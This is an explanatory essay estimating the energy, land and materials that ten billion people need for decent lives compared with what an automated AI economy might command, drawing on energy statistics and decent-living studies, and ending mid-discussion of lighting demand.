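# How much energy, land and matter a flourishing humanity needs compared with an expanding AI economy

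## The comparison, its units and today's figures

An economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work could keep growing long after it has supplied everyone with food, housing, medicine and transport. People would then live on some share of its energy, land and materials. Estimating that share means dividing the amount needed for good human lives by the amount available to the economy. Both amounts are uncertain, but in some cases they differ so much that even a rough ratio is informative.

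Take energy. An average American accounts for about 9 kilowatts (kW) of power, counting a share of the country's factories, farms and offices as well as heating and driving. Ten billion people, somewhat more than the 8.2 billion alive in 2025, would at that level use

10,000,000,000 × 9,000 watts = 9 × 10^13 watts,

or 90 terawatts (TW; a terawatt is a trillion watts). The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.4 × 10^-13, roughly one part in four trillion.

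The world's energy supply in 2025 was about 21 TW, based on the *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. The same 90 TW is more than four times that supply. Both comparisons assume the same people with the same comforts. Nearly all of the difference comes from how big the AI economy gets, and the comparison with the Sun's output assumes that somebody can capture it.

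### What the ratio measures

The human fraction is the energy, land or matter that people use or need kept for them, divided by the total available to the AI economy. "Kept for them" covers things that nobody consumes, such as a forest that holds back floodwater. Each resource has its own fraction, and these can differ greatly. Ten billion people might need a tiny share of the Sun's power but a large share of the Earth's farmland, because solar collectors in space don't add farmland.

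An AI economy means production run almost entirely by AI systems and robots, whoever owns it. None exists yet. The closest category in the energy statistics is data centres, though much of their work has little to do with AI. The IEA found that data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, and that they accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use but only a small share of the growth worldwide.

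Flourishing here means meeting a material standard: enough floor space, food, warmth, hospital care, travel and so on. This standard doesn't define the good life, since someone could meet it and still be lonely or unfree. The researchers Rao and Min similarly listed minimum material requirements for human flourishing, as an alternative to measuring poverty by income. *How Much Power Do We Need?*, an open textbook chapter from UW Pressbooks, describes their list and the energy estimates that later researchers built on it. A small human fraction would show that meeting such a standard takes relatively little energy, land and matter, but not that whoever controls the economy would choose to meet it.

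### Power and energy

Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule per second. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts. Over a day, that adds up to 8.6 million joules, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories, which is about what an adult eats. Ten billion resting bodies therefore use about one terawatt, and an American who uses 9 kW uses as much power as 90 resting bodies.

Confusion creeps in because the everyday units disguise which of the two they measure. The kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill is an amount of energy: one kilowatt sustained for an hour, or 3.6 million joules. National statistics, meanwhile, often come in exajoules a year (an exajoule, EJ, is 10^18 joules), and energy per year is a power. To convert, divide by the 31.56 million seconds in a year. The IEA's world total for 2025 was 655 EJ, so

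655 × 10^18 joules ÷ 31.56 million seconds = 20.8 × 10^12 watts, or 20.8 TW.

One gigajoule (GJ, a billion joules) a year is about 32 watts. The average person uses 80 GJ a year, or 2.5 kW, which is about the draw of an electric kettle running continuously.

Power is the better measure for this comparison because sunlight arrives at a steady rate, so an economy that runs on it has a fixed number of watts to share out. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are a store of energy, and an economy can burn them at any rate until they run out.

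### Primary and final energy

Statisticians measure energy at more than one point on its way to the user. Primary energy is energy as taken from nature, before losses in power stations and refineries. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or petrol in the tank. If a power station burns coal containing 300 units of energy to deliver 100 units of electricity, it adds 300 to the primary total and 100 to the final total.

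More energy is lost after delivery, since a petrol engine turns most of its fuel into heat. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the think tank Ember counts both kinds of loss and puts the waste at two-thirds of the world's energy supply. Ember adds that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of its petrol equivalent. The energy news site Carbon Brief reports in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* that fossil fuels make up 86% of primary energy but do a much smaller share of the useful work, since burning them wastes about two-thirds of their energy.

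This affects the human fraction because an AI economy that ran on solar power would not burn fuel to generate electricity, so people could keep today's comforts on much less primary energy than today's statistics suggest. The saving could approach a factor of three if electric machines replaced nearly everything that burns fuel, though some uses, such as long-distance flight, are hard to electrify.

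Even estimates of total primary energy supply differ between sources, though the difference hardly matters here. The Energy Institute puts world supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, about 8% below the IEA's 655 EJ. Their fossil fuel figures are nearly the same. The IEA's figures for coal, oil and gas add up to 522 EJ, and fossil fuels make up 86% of the Energy Institute's total, which is about the same amount. The gap must therefore come from other sources of energy, most likely from how much firewood and other biomass each body includes.

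### Footprints, flows and stocks

A country's domestic use leaves out much of what its people depend on. A footprint includes everything used worldwide to supply what they consume, imports included. For materials, the two formulas appear in the International Resource Panel's *Understanding Natural Resource Use with the IRP Global Material Flows Database*, a guide to the UN's main record of what the world digs up and harvests:

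- Domestic material consumption = domestic extraction + imports − exports
- Material footprint = domestic extraction + raw material equivalent of imports − raw material equivalent of exports

The raw material equivalent of a product is all the ore, fuel and stone used to make it. Suppose an imported car weighs 1.5 tonnes and took 15 tonnes of raw material to produce (both numbers are invented). It adds 1.5 tonnes to the importing country's domestic consumption and 15 tonnes to its footprint. A rich country that imports its manufactured goods can therefore appear to use little material when measured by domestic consumption. The two measures give the same world total, because imports and exports cancel, but the difference matters whenever one country is used as a model for everyone else.

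For materials, the comparison must also distinguish flows from stocks. A flow is the material used each year, while a stock is the material held in buildings, machines and goods in use. If a stock stays the same size, the yearly flow needed to maintain it is the stock divided by its lifetime. For example, replacing a house that weighs 160 tonnes (again an invented figure) and stands for 80 years takes an average of 2 tonnes of material a year. Energy can be averaged in the same way, and UW Pressbooks spreads the energy used to make a refrigerator over the 14 years for which it typically runs. Food and fuel don't become a lasting part of the stock, so people have to replace them continually.

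### What people use now

The energy and electricity figures below are from the IEA. The farmland figure is from *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), gives both the built-up land figure and the population of 8.2 billion. The materials total of 106 billion tonnes a year is from the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024), the latest major UN assessment of materials, as reported by DevelopmentAid (2024).

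| Resource | World total | Per person | Year and source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy supply (primary) | 655 EJ a year (20.8 TW) | 80 GJ a year (2.5 kW) | 2025, IEA |
| Electricity generated | 32,132 billion kWh a year (3.7 TW) | 3,900 kWh a year (450 W) | 2025, IEA |
| Farmland | 48 million km² | 5,900 m² | 2023, FAO |
| Built-up land | 0.5 million km² | 63 m² | 2025, UN DESA |
| Materials extracted | 106 billion tonnes a year | 13 tonnes a year | 2024 report, International Resource Panel |

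The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Most electricity is generated from the primary energy in the row above it, and the materials total includes fossil fuels, crops, metal ores, and minerals such as sand and gravel.

The table uses an average of 13 tonnes of materials a person a year, or about 35 kg a day, which is 106 billion tonnes divided among 8.2 billion people. DevelopmentAid's average of 39 kg a day, or 14 tonnes a year, is too high for those totals.

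Land is the resource people already use a large share of. Farmland covers 37% of the world's land, or about four-fifths of a football pitch per person, and two-thirds of that farmland is pasture. The FAO puts cropland alone at 0.19 hectares (1,900 m²) per person.

Farmland covers more than ninety times as much ground as built-up land. The UN figure for built-up land comes from satellite images and includes warehouses, airports and shopping centres as well as homes, but it omits open spaces within towns, so it understates how much land towns occupy. UN DESA reports 143 m² of built-up land a person for Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand combined. At that rate, built-up land for ten billion people would cover 1.4 million km², about 1% of all land. Any serious conflict over land between people and an AI economy would therefore be far more about food than housing, at least while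 people grow food the way they do now.

### Four reference levels

Four levels of energy use serve as yardsticks for everything from modest comfort to great affluence.

| Level | Power per person | Ten billion people | Kind of energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent | 0.7 kW | 7 TW | Final |
| World average | 2.5 kW | 25 TW | Primary |
| United States | 9 kW | 90 TW | Primary |
| Generous | 100 kW | 1,000 TW | Round figure |

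Ten billion resting bodies use one terawatt, so the third column also gives the power supplied per person as a multiple of what a resting body uses. The multiple is seven at the decent level and a thousand at the generous one.

The decent level is based on a published list of goods and services that researchers consider necessary for wellbeing. It is set somewhat above an estimate summarised by UW Pressbooks of 485 watts a person, which assumes very efficient houses, vehicles and appliances. The world average is the IEA's total divided by population. For the United States, the IEA gives an energy supply of 93 EJ in 2025, or 8.7 kW a person for a population of roughly 340 million, rounded up here to 9 kW. This figure covers domestic supply, so it leaves out the energy that foreign factories use to make goods for American buyers and includes the energy that American factories use to make exports.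 The generous level is not based on statistics. It is about eleven times the US level, roughly equivalent to a family car's engine running at full power day and night for each person on Earth.

The first level is final energy and the next two are primary energy, so the step from 0.7 to 2.5 kW looks larger than it is. If two-thirds of primary energy is lost, as Ember estimates, the average person gets about 0.8 kW of useful energy. Final energy per person must therefore be between 0.8 and 2.5 kW. Even 0.8 kW is above the 0.7 kW needed for a decent life, so the world already delivers enough energy for decent lives on average, although some people get far less.

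None of the four labels is a recommendation. Judging whether 0.7 kW is enough for a decent life, and what anyone would do with 100 kW, requires looking at houses, diets and machines.

Estimates of energy use per person need to be more precise when the total supply is smaller. If the US level overstates future needs by a factor of three, correcting it lowers the ratio in the solar example from one part in four trillion to one part in thirteen trillion, which should not change anyone's conclusions. On an Earth that supplies 21 TW, the same correction lowers the power needed for ten billion people at an American standard of living from 90 TW, which is far out of reach, to 30 TW, about one and a half times what the world already produces.

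## The energy a decent life requires

Researchers have estimated the energy a decent life requires in two ways. One is to list the goods and services such a life includes and add up the energy needed to supply them, which gives roughly 15 to 40 GJ per person per year. The other is to compare countries and look for the level of energy use beyond which health, schooling and other outcomes stop improving. Most studies of this kind put that level at 100 GJ or more. Ten billion people would use about 5 TW at 15 GJ each and 32 TW at 100 GJ each. The world supplies 21 TW, which would be more than enough at the lower figure but too little at the higher one.

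### Adding up a list of goods

Researchers call the first method bottom-up. It has four steps:

1. List the goods and services that a decent life includes.
2. Set an amount of each per person, such as litres of hot water a day.
3. Find the energy each unit takes, both to make it and to run it.
4. Multiply each amount by its energy per unit, and add up the results.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy it would take to give everyone in the world a decent life in 2050. It starts from Rao and Min's list of material requirements, which includes an item only if it satisfies a basic need, doesn't stop other people from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet the need or the one that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

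In this model, a household of four shares a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. Each person has 15 square metres of floor space, counting 10 of their own and a quarter of a 20-square-metre shared area. People travel between 5,000 and 15,000 km a year, with the longer distances in sparsely populated countries. The model also includes schools and hospitals, whose floor space depends on the number of pupils and beds.

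The table shows the calculation for five of the items. The amounts and the energy per unit are from Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, and the last column is their product. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules, and a kilojoule (kJ) is a thousand.

| Item | Amount per person | Energy per unit | GJ a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | about 2,100 kilocalories a day | 3 kJ per kilocalorie | 2.3 |
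| Hot water | 20 litres a day | 96–220 kJ per litre | 0.7–1.6 |
| Heating and cooling | 15 m² | 20–60 MJ per m² a year | 0.3–0.9 |
| New clothes | 4 kg a year | 100 MJ per kg | 0.4 |
| Running a fridge-freezer | a quarter of one | 0.44 GJ a year | 0.1 |

The figure for food covers the energy used to produce and supply it, not the energy in the food itself. The energy used to make durable things is spread over their lifetimes. Building a home takes 2 to 4 GJ per square metre, so one person's 15 square metres take 30 to 60 GJ. Over the life of the building, that comes to about 0.5 GJ a year, roughly as much as heating and cooling the space.

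The total is 15.3 GJ per person a year, equivalent to the 485 watts that UW Pressbooks quotes. Food and travel take about 3 GJ each. Housing, health care and hygiene take about 1.5 GJ each, and clothing, schools and communications take nearly 2 GJ between them. The remaining 3 GJ goes to shops, freight and the infrastructure that supplies power. Needs vary little between countries, from 13 GJ to 18.4 GJ in Kyrgyzstan, where people need a lot of heating and travel long distances. A world population of about 9.7 billion would need 149 EJ of final energy a year, over 60% below recent use.

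### How the total moves with the assumptions

The 15.3 GJ depends on using very efficient equipment everywhere. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume, for example, that the world replaces all its buildings with advanced new ones. Their transport assumptions are similarly ambitious. If the average person travels about 10,000 km a year, the 3 GJ for transport allows 0.3 MJ per kilometre, including the energy to build the vehicles, roads and railways. A petrol car that burns 7 litres per 100 km uses about 2.3 MJ per kilometre in fuel alone. They reach the lower figure by assuming efficient vehicles that are usually full and a lot of public transport, walking and cycling.

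The researchers also tried laxer assumptions:

- **Higher demand (24 GJ).** Households shrink from four people to three, floor space rises by about 80%, and people use twice as much hot water. They also fly and drive more, waste more food and eat more animal products. (The authors call this a 40% jump, but going from 15 to 24 GJ is closer to 60%.)
- **Less advanced technology (26 GJ).** Heating and cooling a square metre takes about four times as much energy, and moving a vehicle takes about twice as much.
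- **Both together (about 40 GJ).** This is just under 400 EJ a year worldwide.

The method multiplies amounts by energy per unit, so the effects of higher demand and weaker technology also multiply. Higher demand raises the total by a factor of about 1.6 and weaker technology by about 1.7. Together they raise it by a factor of about 2.7, from 15.3 GJ to about 41 GJ. Even the combined case is more efficient than the present world, and the paper describes all of its scenarios as ambitious.

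Other bottom-up studies give similar totals. In 1985 the physicist José Goldemberg and three colleagues argued that one kilowatt a person, or about 32 GJ a year, would cover basic needs "and much more". Rao, Min and Mastrucci (2019), as cited by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, estimated that decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa would take 12 to 24 GJ a person. In *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) put the world's requirement after 2040 at 156 EJ a year, which is 16 or 17 GJ a person for a population of nine to ten billion. They found that needs differ between countries by up to a factor of four, depending on climate, diet, urbanisation and transport networks. They also estimated that building the missing homes, roads and other infrastructure would take a one-off 290 EJ, less than two years' worth of the annual requirement.

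The three recent studies confirm one another less than they seem to, because all three build on Rao and Min's list and Rao is an author of each. Goldemberg's estimate, which is about twice as high, is more independent because his group compiled its own list. That list predates mobile phones and the internet.

### From a minimum to an average

The estimates so far assume that everyone gets the same, apart from differences in climate, age and distance. Real countries are unequal, so for the poorest people to reach the minimum while others consume more, average consumption has to be above the minimum. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, estimated how far above for 119 countries. Their minimum is 22 GJ per person a year, or 0.7 kW, which is the decent reference level. It is higher than the 15.3 GJ estimated in 2020 because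 they assume the best technology available now instead of the best expected by 2050.

To get from the minimum to the average, they used a formula based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. They say the average must be 1.5 times the minimum when the Gini coefficient for energy is 0.20, twice the minimum at 0.33 and three times at 0.50. All of these values fit

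average ÷ minimum = (1 + G) ÷ (1 − G),

where G is the Gini coefficient. "Minimum" here means what the poorest tenth of the population use. The formula depends on an assumed shape for the distribution, but the authors tried another shape and got broadly the same results.

In India, for example, the minimum is estimated at 20.5 GJ per person and the Gini coefficient for energy at 0.3. The multiplier is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.85, so the average Indian would have to use 20.5 × 1.85 = 38 GJ for the poorest to reach the minimum. India's actual footprint is 17 GJ per person, which is less than half of that and too low for everyone to reach the minimum even if energy were shared equally. Brazil and South Africa also fall short at present levels of inequality, but they would have enough if they became as equal as Norway or Slovenia.

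Averaged over all countries, the requirement is 22 GJ a person, or 43 GJ if inequality within countries stays as it is. Actual use was 55 GJ in 2015, the latest year in the data. The world as a whole therefore already uses enough final energy for everyone to live decently, even if no country becomes more equal. Half of the countries still don't use enough, because energy use is so uneven, ranging from about 3 GJ a person in Uganda and Malawi to over 200 GJ in the United States.

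An earlier paper by the same lead author, *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* (Millward-Hopkins, 2022), found a similar multiplier using a different method. It kept everyone at or above the decent standard and let better-off people have more of things such as floor space, travel and clothes, but not more schooling or hospital care. With inequality at the level that survey respondents call fair, world energy use rose by 40%, from 125 to 175 EJ. With inequality closer to what exists within countries now, it more than doubled, to 269 EJ. Combining that level of inequality with today's best technology and a population of ten billion gives about 460 EJ, or 46 GJ a person, close to the 43 GJ in the 2025 study.

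Inequality could matter even more in an AI economy, where a few owners might consume far more than everyone else. *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026) estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.67 for final energy across the world, with the top 1% using about a fifth of the total. The formula then gives a multiplier of five, which turns 22 GJ into 111 GJ, or 35 TW for ten billion people. At a Gini coefficient of 0.9, the multiplier is 19. Both coefficients lie outside the range the formula was meant for, so the multipliers are only rough guides. Most of the energy in these cases goes to consumption above the minimum, so a decent life does not require it, but people would still use it.

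Bringing only the poorest up to the minimum takes much less. Bento and colleagues say that it would add 68 EJ, or about 17%, to the world's final energy use. Even this looks too high, because they find only about half of the population at or below a threshold of 13 to 18 GJ. At 18 GJ each, half of the world's 7.7 billion people in 2019 would use about 69 EJ in total, including the energy they already use.

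### Comparing countries

The top-down method starts from national statistics. Researchers plot an outcome such as life expectancy against energy use per person, fit a curve, and find where it flattens. They don't have to decide how many square metres of floor space a person needs, because the data include all the ways countries use energy.

*Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson, Ahlström and colleagues, 2022) compares nine measures of wellbeing with energy use. The data cover 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health*. The paper examines how well the best countries, rather than the average country, do at each level of energy use. This reduces the influence of countries that do badly for reasons other than energy, such as those with plenty of energy but poor health care.

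Eight of the nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply, improved steeply with energy use and then levelled off between 10 and 75 GJ of primary energy per person, five of them by 30 GJ. The ninth, air quality, kept improving up to 125 GJ. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the world average of 79 GJ, compared with 284 GJ in the United States, could in principle allow everyone at least 95% of the best performance on every measure if it were shared equally.

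These figures probably understate what the successful countries need, because Jackson and colleagues measured domestic energy supply instead of energy footprints, which leaves out the energy used to make imported goods. Malta, a small island state, is among their ten best performers relative to energy use.

Most other studies have found higher thresholds. Burke (2020), in *Energy-Sufficiency for a Just Transition*, reviewed 18 studies from 2010 to 2019 and recorded the level of energy use beyond which each found that wellbeing barely improved. These levels ranged from 60 to 221 GJ of primary energy per person and averaged 132 GJ. Eleven were between 100 and 150 GJ.

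Burke's procedure favours high numbers because it looked for a maximum useful amount of energy and took the highest value whenever a study reported several. Half of the studies also measured wellbeing with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Since income and energy use rise together, the index can keep rising with energy use after health and education have stopped improving. Burke makes the same criticism and recommends measures that depend less on income.

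### Why the answers differ several-fold

Burke's average of 132 GJ is more than eight times the 15.3 GJ of the 2020 bottom-up study. Part of the gap arises because Burke's figures are for primary energy, while the study's is for final energy. Worldwide, final energy is about 70% of primary energy, so Burke's average is equivalent to about 92 GJ of final energy, which is still about six times the study's figure.

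Most of the remaining difference comes from asking different questions. Bottom-up researchers ask how little energy would be enough if equipment were efficient and nobody had much more than they needed. Comparisons of countries measure how much energy was used to get good outcomes with leaky houses, petrol cars, inequality and a good deal of luxury and waste. The factors already given account for much of the difference. Dropping the ambitious assumptions raises the bottom-up estimate from 15.3 GJ to about 40 GJ, and doubling that for inequality gives about 80 GJ, not far from 92 GJ. The two adjustments overlap somewhat, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the methods don't contradict each other.

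McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, came close to testing this directly. They priced Rao and Min's list at what the goods cost in Britain, then used a model of world trade to trace the energy used through Britain's actual supply chains in 2012. Supplying the list took 89 GJ a person, compared with 255 GJ for the average British resident. Essentially the same list takes 15 GJ with the best technology.

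They attribute the gap to those supply chains and to indirect energy uses that bottom-up studies tend to miss, such as infrastructure and administration. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues accept that their method tends to give underestimates, because researchers are more likely to forget an item than to count it twice. The accounting may also differ, since McElroy and O'Neill put India's footprint at 33 GJ, about twice the 17 GJ in the 2025 study. Their other figures may be high by a similar factor.

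The bottom-up figures seem the better guide for an AI economy because it could replace today's equipment and supply chains. But the missing items are a reason to prefer 22 GJ to 15.3 GJ, and to treat even 22 GJ as a low estimate.

### No country has done it yet

People in India, Tanzania and Ethiopia use about 15 to 17 GJ each on average, close to the 2020 estimate of what a decent life requires, but many of them lack decent housing, health care or sanitation. According to a study abstract reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Satisfying Human Needs at Low Energy Use*, no country sufficiently meets human needs at a sustainable level of energy use. The low estimates are therefore engineering calculations that no country has shown to work in practice.

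The 22 GJ figure relies only on technology that people can already buy, such as the most efficient electric cars now widely available, but no country has tried using all of it at once. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite studies showing that countries have achieved good outcomes with less energy over time, which is some evidence of progress. The obstacles they emphasise are political and economic, including the cost of getting advanced technology to poor countries. Automated construction might lower that cost a great deal, but it wouldn't help with anything the researchers had left off the list.

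### Correlation across countries

A separate problem with the top-down studies is that they show only correlations between energy use and outcomes. Air quality, for example, improves with energy use up to 125 GJ, but burning more fuel doesn't clean the air. According to Jackson, countries tend to clean up only after they have become wealthy and their people demand it. A government could presumably pass the same clean-air laws at 60 GJ.

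A threshold of 132 GJ doesn't show that people need that much energy, and a flat curve above 75 GJ doesn't show that a country now using 200 GJ could cut back to 75 GJ without harm. Burke says the review provides no evidence of causes, and suggests following countries over time instead of comparing them in a single year.

The bottom-up method largely avoids this problem, because physics determines how much energy it takes to heat 20 litres of water. Its weakness is that meeting every requirement on the list may not give someone a good life. Rao and Min describe their requirements as necessary for wellbeing but not sufficient.

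### A minimum is not flourishing

McElroy and O'Neill object to the list more strongly. Read literally, it covers nine years of schooling, and health care at 18% of what Britain spends. It omits beds, cutlery, police and government, so they set spending on all of these to zero. They write that such a life "does not seem very decent". Millward-Hopkins and colleagues were somewhat more generous, including a laptop for each household and schooling from age 5 to 19, but they also left out government.

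McElroy and O'Neill calculated the energy needed for a "good life" based on what focus groups of British residents considered the minimum acceptable. It includes furniture, universities, most of the present health service, domestic holidays and the occasional meal out, as well as government and the upkeep of buildings and machines. This takes 165 GJ a person each year, 1.85 times as much as the bare list with the same supply chains. If the ratio also held for efficient technology, the 22 GJ minimum would become about 41 GJ, or 1.3 kW. This is a rough guess, because the extra items might be harder or easier to make efficient than the basic ones. But it suggests that moving from a spartan life to one that British people would accept as a minimum less than doubles energy use, which is a smaller difference than that between good and poor technology.

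In *Universal Energy Abundance*, written for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Shastry and Elkind (2026) argue for much higher benchmarks. They say targets for poor countries have concentrated on households and neglected the farms, factories, ports and transport networks that create jobs. A common definition of access to electricity requires only 50 to 100 kWh a person a year, enough for a couple of light bulbs and a phone charger. They propose dividing development into tiers at 10, 40 and 100 GJ of primary energy a person. The energy historian Vaclav Smil, whose work they draw on, associates about 40 GJ with early industrialisation, as in China in the 1980s, and 100 to 150 GJ with modern developed economies. Shastry and Elkind point out that no country has reached high economic output with low energy use.

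This is a strong argument about how countries have become rich, but only part of it applies here. A poor country today needs energy for industry partly because its people have to earn a living, often by making goods for export. In an AI economy people would not need factories for employment, and a factory's energy use would count towards the human fraction only if the factory made things for people. Shastry and Elkind also expect their tiers to change as efficiency improves. Their argument is stronger for things that bottom-up lists tend to omit, such as ports, laboratories, public administration and spare capacity for emergencies. A benchmark of 100 GJ allows for all of these at roughly today's efficiency. It equals 3.2 kW of primary energy a person, a little above the world average and about a third of the US level.

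## Whether energy demand levels off as people grow rich

People who can afford more than they need usually buy more, so a benchmark such as 100 GJ a person could badly underestimate what a rich population would use. In an AI economy, incomes might be far higher than today's and energy far cheaper. So far, energy use per person has levelled off in most rich countries. Americans use less than they did in 1970, although their incomes have more than doubled. But energy has not become drastically cheaper in that time, so this record is better evidence about rising incomes than about very cheap energy.

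### The record since 1970

The average American used 10.1 kW of primary energy in 1970 and 9.4 kW in 2009, according to data in Kulionis (2019), *Energy Embodied in Trade, 1970–2014*. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 8.7 kW. Use per person peaked in 1978–79, and BloombergQuint's *Hey, Energy, We're Kind Of Over You* puts use in 2020 at 22% below that peak. The pandemic exaggerates the drop, but average use per person was still 10% lower in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Total US energy use reached its record of 99 quadrillion British thermal units in 2007 and was 96 quadrillion in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). The population grew by about 40 million between those two years, so use per person fell by about 14%.

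Energy use per person in Western Europe and Japan levelled off at about half the US level. In 2015 the average person used 5.1 kW in France, 4.9 kW in Japan and 4.1 kW in the UK, based on figures from the American Geosciences Institute. Britain's use stayed around 5 kW from 1970 to 2005, then fell. France's rose from 3.8 kW in 1970 to 5.7 kW in 2005, partly because it built so many nuclear power stations, whose waste heat counts as primary energy. In 2024 total energy use was flat in the European Union, down 1% in Japan and up 1% in the US, according to DevelopmentAid's *Global energy consumption patterns*.

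### How much of the plateau survives once imports are counted

To see how much of the plateau comes from closing factories and importing goods instead, Kulionis estimated energy footprints using input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables let researchers trace the energy used to make a product through its suppliers, including foreign ones.

| Change in energy use per person | Domestic, c. 1970–2009 | Footprint, c. 1970–2009 | Domestic, 2000–2014 | Footprint, 2000–2014 |
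| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −4% | +3% | −12% | −17% |
| United Kingdom | −9% | +20% | −29% | −17% |
| France | +36% | +49% | −20% | −12% |
| Germany | no data | no data | −6% | −9% |
| Japan | no data | no data | −13% | −19% |

The two periods come from different data, and Kulionis had to change methods between 1990 and 1995, so small differences mean little. The US plateau mostly remains when imports are counted. The US footprint was about the same in 2009 as in the early 1970s, while income per person had doubled. Britain's domestic use was flat from the start, but its footprint grew by 39% up to 2005 and then fell, so counting imports delays its plateau by about thirty years. Footprints fell in all five countries after 2000, so moving factories abroad can't explain the recent decline.

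Counting the energy used to make imported goods still raises rich countries' energy use somewhat. Our World in Data's *How much energy do countries consume when we take offshoring into account?* (2021) puts net imports of energy in goods at 10–15% of domestic use for most of Western Europe and the US. That would raise the US reference level from 9 kW to about 10 kW. Kulionis and Wood (2020) found in *Explaining decoupling in high income countries* that changes in where goods came from added roughly 0.5% a year to the energy footprints of the US, Britain, France and Denmark between 1995 and 2009, or about 7% in total.

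The footprint per person has not levelled off in every rich country. Between 2000 and 2014 it rose by 10% in Norway, 12% in Canada and 33% in Australia. All three export a lot of fuel, and high commodity prices were making them richer at the time, which may partly explain the rise. Whatever the cause, these exceptions are a reason not to treat the plateau as a law.

### Why energy use stopped rising

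High prices are the most obvious cause. According to the Energy Institute, crude oil cost ten times as much in 1980 as at the start of the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973, then by 2.2% a year until a second price shock in 1979. It then fell and took ten years to recover. In the EU, the UK and Japan, it has never exceeded its 1979 level. Coal, gas and nuclear power replaced only part of the missing oil.

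Prices can't be the full explanation, though, because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low for most of the next fifteen years. Between 1985 and 2000, US income per person rose by 43%, but energy use per person rose by only 8%. Some of the habits, fuel-economy rules and better machines that expensive oil had led to evidently remained after prices fell.

Efficiency probably did the most to hold energy use down. Kulionis and Wood found that the two main forces on energy footprints were rising consumption, which increased them, and falling energy use per unit of consumption, which reduced them. In recent years, efficiency gains in foreign factories reduced footprints more than gains at home did. American drivers covered more miles in 2025 than in 2024 but burned 1% less petrol because their vehicles had become more efficient (EIA, 2026). They could afford the fuel. The agency had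 expected petrol to take less than 2% of disposable income that year, the smallest share since 2005 apart from 2020 (OK Energy Today, *EIA predicts drivers will spend less on gasoline this year*, 2025).

A plateau that depends on efficiency rising as fast as consumption is less secure in the long run than one where people no longer want to consume more, because efficiency has physical limits. Once electric motors have replaced petrol engines, for example, there is very little room to make the motors more efficient.

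The shift from manufacturing to services is another common explanation, but it mostly explains why energy use per dollar has fallen. If a country keeps making the same amount of steel while its accounting industry grows, its energy use per dollar falls but its energy use per person rises slightly. In an extreme case, Ireland's GDP jumped by 25% when multinationals moved their intellectual property there for tax reasons, with no material effect on energy demand, according to the Energy Institute's *Country Transition Tracker*. Services hold down energy use per person only if people spend money on them that they would otherwise have spent on something more energy-intensive.

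Finally, some needs can be fully met. Once every room in a house is at 21°C, its owner has no use for more heat, however cheap it is. Travel also has a limit, since people have only so many hours a day to spend on it. But these limits don't directly cap energy use, because the owner can buy a bigger house and the traveller can go faster. When a vehicle doubles its speed, air resistance quadruples and the vehicle covers twice the distance in an hour. If air resistance accounts for nearly all of its energy use, that hour takes about eight times the energy.

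Energy use also levels off at a much higher level in some countries than in others, which can't be explained by people's needs having been met. The average American uses more than twice as much energy as the average Briton, even after counting imports, though both countries have high standards of living. Larger houses, longer travel distances and cheaper fuel seem more likely reasons than greater needs.

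### How demand responds to income and price

Economists summarise these responses with two numbers. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use changes when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. The price elasticity is the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1% and income stays the same, and it is normally negative. If both stay constant, then for large changes

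new use ÷ old use = (new income ÷ old income)^(income elasticity) × (new price ÷ old price)^(price elasticity).

Suppose that income doubles and the price of energy halves, with an income elasticity of 0.5 and a price elasticity of −0.5. Use changes by a factor of 2^0.5 × 0.5^(−0.5) = 1.41 × 1.41 = 2. A household would use twice as much energy at half the price, so its bill would stay the same and take half as large a share of its income. Other elasticities give very different results for the same change:

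| Income elasticity | Price elasticity | Energy use | Energy bill | Share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | × 1.15 | × 0.57 | × 0.29 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | × 2 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1 |

In the top row, energy demand is nearly saturated. In the bottom row, people spend a fixed share of their income on energy, so whenever the price falls, they spend all the savings on using more.

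### Two centuries of heating, transport and light

Lighting looks like the bottom row. J. Y. Tsao and co-authors (2010) gathered data on light from three centuries and six continents, and found that it had always cost a nearly constant share of GDP, as Intagliata reports in *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost*. The share was about 0.7%. If spending is a fixed share of income, then

amount of light = share × income ÷ price of light,

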